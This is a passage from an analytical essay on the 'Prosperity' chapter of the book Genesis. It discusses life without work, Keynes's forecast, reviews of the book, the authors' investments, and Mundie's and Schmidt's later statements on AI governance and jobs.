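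The most important result for *Genesis* may be the reason the job helped. Workers felt more valuable to their families, having earned the same amount of money that the cash group was given. The researchers found little sign that companionship or service to the community made the difference.

### Keynes saw the same future and dreaded it

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression began. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and that humanity might be close to solving "the economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*,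 finds that the rich countries are on course to reach or exceed Keynes's growth forecast by 2030.

Keynes also looked at the rich to see how others might live, and he reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt. He called the rich an "advance guard" spying out the promised land, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously". But he meant people with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties", which may explain the disagreement. The Dutch millionaires have duties and ties through their jobs and volunteering, while an heir living on an allowance may have few. On this reading, money by itself does neither group much harm or good, and systems for connection and participation would have to provide the duties and ties that the heirs lacked.

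The two forecasts also differ over instinct. *Genesis* expects instinct to rescue people from idleness. Keynes thought nature had shaped human instincts for the struggle to survive, so ending that struggle would deprive people of their traditional purpose. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", which he said was already common among wives whose wealth had relieved them of their old tasks. Both could be right, because people may keep wanting to strive and still be miserable if they have nothing to strive for.

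Stevenson tells a later version of the housewives' story. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the drudgery, but standards of cleanliness rose at first, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt that this work no longer had much point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Women found a way out through education, civic life and, for a great many, paid work. Their participation in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. This gives some support to the claim that such problems are transitional, but if AI does the paid work, people will not have the way out that so many of those women used.

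Keynes's remedy was to share out whatever work remained. He thought a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's need to work for a long time. The refugees' job took half that, and it still helped. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, based on a large German survey, also suggests that working hours make little difference to most of the benefits Jahoda listed. So a short week could be a good transition while some human work is left. Rich countries have never tried it on the scale Keynes imagined. They took most of their new wealth as goods and kept full-time jobs, so a century of growth has not really tested whether whole populations can live well without work.

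Keynes agreed that unemployment caused by technology was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", but such phases can be long. Stevenson notes that British workers' wages barely rose between 1760 and 1840 while output per person grew. A typical worker born as the new machines spread had stopped working before the gains reached workers. If the adjustment to AI takes that long, millions of people would spend their whole lives in it, even if Genesis is right that it is a transition.

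### Pride when machines do it better

Pleasure in work should survive automation fairly easily. People grow tomatoes that cost more than the ones in the shop. Chess players still find the game worthwhile, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and a phone could now beat them.

Pride is more fragile, especially pride in being the best. Lee Sedol may have felt wonder at AlphaGo's famous move, but in 2019 he retired from professional Go, saying that even the top human player now faced an opponent that could not be beaten. An amateur who has just beaten her brother for the first time has lost nothing, but Lee had built his life on a kind of excellence that the machine made second-rate. Stevenson expects many knowledge workers to face something similar, as skills that once showed their competence stop impressing anyone.

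Other people take pride in being needed, and the Rohingya experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Abundance also causes the most trouble here. A surgeon who kept operating for pleasure and pride after AI could do it much more safely would be putting her patients' health at risk for her own fulfillment, and if she knew this, she could hardly be proud of the work. A volunteer bookkeeper whose charity would have fewer errors without him has the same problem, though with less at stake.

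*Genesis* suggests that people could work as partners of AI, but this helps only as long as the human adds something. In chess, a person and a computer working together could for some years beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner had very little to contribute. A hospital could keep a surgeon in the room to watch the machine, but if she never had anything to correct, she would probably notice that she wasn't needed.

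Pride will be safest where people want a particular person and not just a good result. A daughter wants her father at her match even if a machine could analyze her play better. Stevenson proposes that societies give more honor to such roles, including parent, neighbor, mentor and coach. Most of them already exist, and retired people fill many of them. But each requires someone who wants you there. Stevenson cites a figure that one in four Americans say they have no one to give them social or emotional support, and those people would have the most trouble finding such a role.

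## How was the argument received, and what have the authors said since?

Few reviewers said much about life without work. Most read *Genesis* as a book about war, government and the risk of losing control of AI. This is understandable, since the chapter "Prosperity" fills only 24 of the book's 218 pages, but it makes a good or bad review of the book weak evidence about the chapter.

### Verdicts on the whole book

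*Publishers Weekly* reviewed the book three months before publication, calling it "warmed-over" and saying it added nothing significant to the debate. The reviewer mainly complained that the authors speculate a great deal and offer little evidence. For example, their suggestion that machines could become sentient seemed to the reviewer to rest only on faith in technological progress. The reviewer also thought they paid too little attention to AI's known limitations.

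Peter McCluskey, in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the book's descriptions of current AI are several years out of date and make the technology look weaker than it is. For instance, the authors predict a phase in which machine intelligence may feel similar to that of animals. McCluskey thinks this was briefly plausible around 2021 or 2022, but that AI systems now seem more like human children.

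The rise in AI agents' scores on freelance projects between 2025 and 2026 supports McCluskey on this point. It suggests that the authors were, if anything, too cautious about what machines would soon do. But the complaint about evidence still holds, because machines' ability to do the work doesn't show that goods will become cheap or that most people will be able to buy them.

McCluskey also found the book vague. He could not tell whether the authors consider human extinction worse than the end of democracy, and he dismissed their argument that AI lacks dignity as confused. Still, he thinks the book is somewhat important because it refers without criticism to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. He expects Kissinger's reputation to lead some political and military leaders to take such warnings more seriously. That reputation may also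 lend weight to the forecast of abundance in the book's hopeful chapters, although economics was never Kissinger's field.

The warmest reviews came from Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about technology, and Ajit Balakrishnan in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*. Losey calls the book a red flag and "a beacon of hope", and recommends it while admitting that the philosophy is difficult. Balakrishnan concludes from the authors' careers that whatever they write must be wise and "not the usual tech hype". Their careers are a poor reason to believe a forecast. He also carelessly dates Kissinger's work on the book to 2018 and credits the authors with a warning that Ferguson gives in the foreword.

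Other reviewers were mainly interested in the power of states and companies. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a review for *The Spectator*, compared the mood to that of the months before August 1914. He thought the book was most interesting on how rival states might cooperate, through an international body that licenses AI facilities or a joint protocol between the United States and China. He doubted that either would happen. Coleman, in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal *American Diplomacy*, thought the most compelling part was the warning that private companies could become so powerful that governments would struggle to influence them.

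These readers disagreed about whether the book is hopeful. Reiss thought the authors "don't seem optimistic", and noted their warning that people have a decade at most to get AI right. The *New York Journal of Books* complained of "breathless inevitability", though its reviewer also found depth and caution in the book. The reviewer thought that deference to Kissinger had blunted some of the criticism it needed. The disagreement probably comes from which chapters they had in mind, since the pages on the arms race are much gloomier than those on wealth.

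### Prosperity and work in the reviews

*Kirkus Reviews* is the only trade publication that judged the chapter's argument about leisure. Its verdict on the book as a whole was "Astute if often oddball insights". The reviewer expected readers to "scratch their heads" at the idea that AI's builders foresee an end to poverty, inequality and the need to work. They found "ingenious solutions" in the long discussion of a life of leisure, but thought the subject would not provoke much controversy.

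The review doesn't say which solutions were ingenious, so it is little help in judging them. Its remark about controversy is easier to assess. Keynes dreaded mass leisure, and the research on unemployment gives people good reason to argue about whether he was right. The subject may have seemed tame in October 2024 because the end of work still felt far away.

Losey gives the chapter the most space, quoting its main passages on wealth, passivity and paid work. He is glad that all three authors agree AI could raise human well-being, and he asks "What kind of life is that?" beside a picture of people staring at screens. But he endorses the argument without testing it. His own career is a small piece of evidence for it, since he retired in 2026 after 45 years as a lawyer and now runs a company that teaches people about AI and quantum law.

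The others mention the topic only in passing. Reiss has one sentence on job losses, which he expects especially among less skilled office workers. The *New York Journal of Books* credits the authors with asking what will happen to "work, identity, and purpose" but does not discuss their answer. Balakrishnan begins by complaining that most books about AI share a grim theme, the loss of jobs, and he was relieved to find *Genesis* different. He does not mention its chapter on a world in which most jobs are gone.

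In a review for *The Times of Israel*'s blogs, Daniel Smith comes closest to an argument about distribution. Smith argues that everybody should share the reward if AI goes right, because everybody shares the risk if it goes wrong. This is a stronger basis for a dividend than generosity, since it treats the payment as owed to people for a danger they did not choose. It would also apply to people in countries with no AI companies, who bear the risk too.

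Trevor Quirk addressed the chapter's underlying question in "Perplexity", an essay on the book that *The Hedgehog Review* published in July 2025. The history site Bunk introduces the essay by asking why technology's promise to relieve people of drudgery is "not enough", a question many of the housewives in Stevenson's account also had reason to ask.

### The "Project Genesis" claim

Some people online have called the book the blueprint for the Genesis Mission, a US government program they refer to as "Project Genesis". President Donald Trump launched the program by executive order in November 2025, a year after the book came out. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform on which AI models trained on federal scientific data can speed up research. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but does not mention the book, its authors or any plan for sharing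 wealth. The book and the program both express the hope that AI will accelerate discovery, but most people who work on AI share that hope, and "Genesis" is an obvious name for anything its creators see as a beginning.

### Do the authors' interests matter?

Smith writes that the authors' optimism "may be colored by their interests", without saying what those interests are. Schmidt's include a stake of about 1% in Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He had invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million. The stake could be worth about $20 billion if Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation that investors were discussing before its planned stock-market listing, though it was unclear whether he had sold any of it.

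Schmidt has other investments that depend on demand for AI, including the AI developer Mistral and Bolt Data & Energy, a company he co-founded to build power plants and data centers in West Texas. Mundie told Marketplace in *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025) that he had begun working on long-term policy with Altman and others at OpenAI about six years earlier.

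Schmidt was almost certainly already an investor in Anthropic when its model impressed Kissinger with a plan for a new religion. Kissinger may well have reached the same view of AI with any other company's model, but the people who taught him about the technology had money or careers invested in it. According to Losey, Kissinger himself thought technologists understood too little about history and people, and told Schmidt that he "should not be in charge of anything". Schmidt agreed that it would be nice if others had a say.

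The obvious reply to Smith is that *Genesis* also warns, in a passage Balakrishnan quotes, that AI companies may gain "totalizing" economic, military and political power. People who only wanted to promote their investments would be unlikely to draw attention to that risk. Some of the schemes for sharing wealth would also cost Schmidt a lot. On a stake worth $20 billion, Altman's 2.5% levy would cost him $500 million in the first year, and Sanders's plan for half public ownership about $10 billion.

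This is a good answer to the charge that the book is an advertisement. But a warning that AI companies could dominate the world also implies that they will be very valuable, so it conflicts less with an investor's interests than it seems to. The warning also doesn't address the chapter's relaxed view of lost jobs. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026), in *Fortune*, reported that Anthropic would need yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a $2 trillion valuation. Much of that money would presumably come from firms that pay for AI to do work they now pay people to do, which gives an investor in such a company a financial reason to believe that those people will be fine.

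Schmidt has something to gain from the claim that adjusting to abundance is "likely a problem of transition." That doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to give the claim less weight, because it rests on the authors' judgment, as *Publishers Weekly* thought the book's forecast did. His interest would matter little if the authors had shown evidence that readers could check.

### Mundie on governance

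Mundie has spent most of his interviews on how to keep AI under control. In February 2025 he told Marketplace that governments would need something like the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that he had spent about four years of his own time thinking about how to design a control system. He said guidelines written by humans would not be enough. He thinks only another AI could judge whether an advanced AI is behaving well, because advanced AI will know more than any group of people. He and others had gone on to build prototypes.

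*Genesis* says that a world with no artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the abilities of a human mind, would be better than a world with even one such system that did not share human aims. The interviewer, Meghan McCarty Carino, asked Mundie why he didn't conclude that people should shut down work on such systems. He answered that this was a lost cause unless every actor on the planet stopped. He proposed instead a system of trust that companies and countries can join, so that governments can identify those who stay out and put economic pressure on them.

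Mundie presents prosperity as the reason for countries to cooperate on this plan, saying the benefits of AI "should be a motivation to come together". But a country that expects almost none of those benefits has much less reason to join than one that expects to receive them, so his plan for control depends partly on the unsolved problem of sharing wealth across borders.

He has kept to this theme. Business Insider posted a video interview with him in January 2026, and its caption on Gondola describes governance as his central concern. He expected AI to improve lives fastest in health care and education, two of the benefits that "Prosperity" promises to remote villages.

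### Schmidt on jobs

Schmidt has said much more about work, and his statements are hard to reconcile. At an investment conference in Saudi Arabia in October 2025, he told Gamble (*Rise of AI will create more jobs than it destroys*, 2025) that forecasts of a billion lost jobs within a decade were "almost certainly false". He argued that firms adopt AI to make more money, which then circulates through the economy, at least where taxes are progressive. He expected that for every job lost, "there's probably more than one job created".

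This is a common argument about earlier machines, and it has mostly held for them. But it works only if people spend the new money on things that other people make. If a hotel replaces its clerks with AI and the owner spends the savings on a meal, a cook may get a job, unless a machine does the cooking. In "Prosperity", machines eventually do most such work. The interview and the chapter are compatible if Schmidt was talking about the next decade and the chapter describes a later time, but then the hardest part of the adjustment would still be ahead.

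A month later, Schmidt wrote an essay for *Time*, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, on the second anniversary of Kissinger's death. He says he is still fundamentally optimistic that AI can reduce global inequality, but the essay is mostly about AI systems that escape human control. While discussing a cyberattack reported by Anthropic, he discloses that he is an investor in the company. He mentions jobs only in part of one sentence, where he predicts that AI will "fuel labor disruptions".

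By July 2026, Eric Schmidt had signed a stronger warning, an open letter organized by Stanford University's digital economy lab. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*. The letter describes a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, with major gains in living standards but also a risk of "large-scale job displacement". It calls for people to build the necessary institutions now. *Genesis* sets a similar condition, that systems for distribution and participation be established, but gives no deadline. Korinek, who organized the initiative, warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

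In October 2026 Schmidt told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's oil fund, that a company with 10,000 employees probably has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", according to Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*. Many of them are "glue people", who plan, coordinate and pass information around. Schmidt said an unnamed friend had recently laid off 20% of his workforce, including people in these roles. He thought companies should find a lawful and humane way to move these people on, for instance into retirement.

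One friend's layoffs and a guess are weak evidence for the loss of a fifth of the jobs in large companies. Even if every large company cut a fifth of its staff, total employment could still grow if new firms hired more people than the old ones let go. But Schmidt lists only a few kinds of people whom companies will still need: great inventors and salespeople, some great leaders, and people to talk to the government. A 50-year-old who has spent her career scheduling projects may not fit any of these groups.

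Asked in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026) why he was still working at 70, Schmidt said, "Meaningful work keeps you engaged and energized". He added that Kissinger believed periods of great change call for "responsibility and action, not detachment". This supports the book's prediction that people will work without needing the money, though Schmidt, who runs a rocket company, is as imperfect an example as the Dutch millionaires.

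Schmidt had a harder time persuading people who were just starting their careers. In May 2026 he told University of Arizona graduates that he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating" (Gizmodo, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Fails to Read Room on AI*) and called such fears rational (eWEEK, *Eric Schmidt Booed as AI Backlash Hits Graduation Stage*, 2026). Some of them booed him anyway. He advised them to take any seat they were offered on a rocket ship without asking which one. That may be good career advice, but it fits poorly with the book's demand that people keep exercising conscious choice.

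After the US elections in November 2026 revealed widespread hostility to AI and its data centers, Schmidt blamed the industry for doing "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". Eric Hal Schwartz, who reported the remark in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*, disagreed. He argued that millions of people have used chatbots and can appreciate the benefits while disliking what AI is doing. Better marketing might help with people who underestimate the technology, but it would do little for a project scheduler who already believes the claims about what AI can do and wants to know how she will pay her rent.
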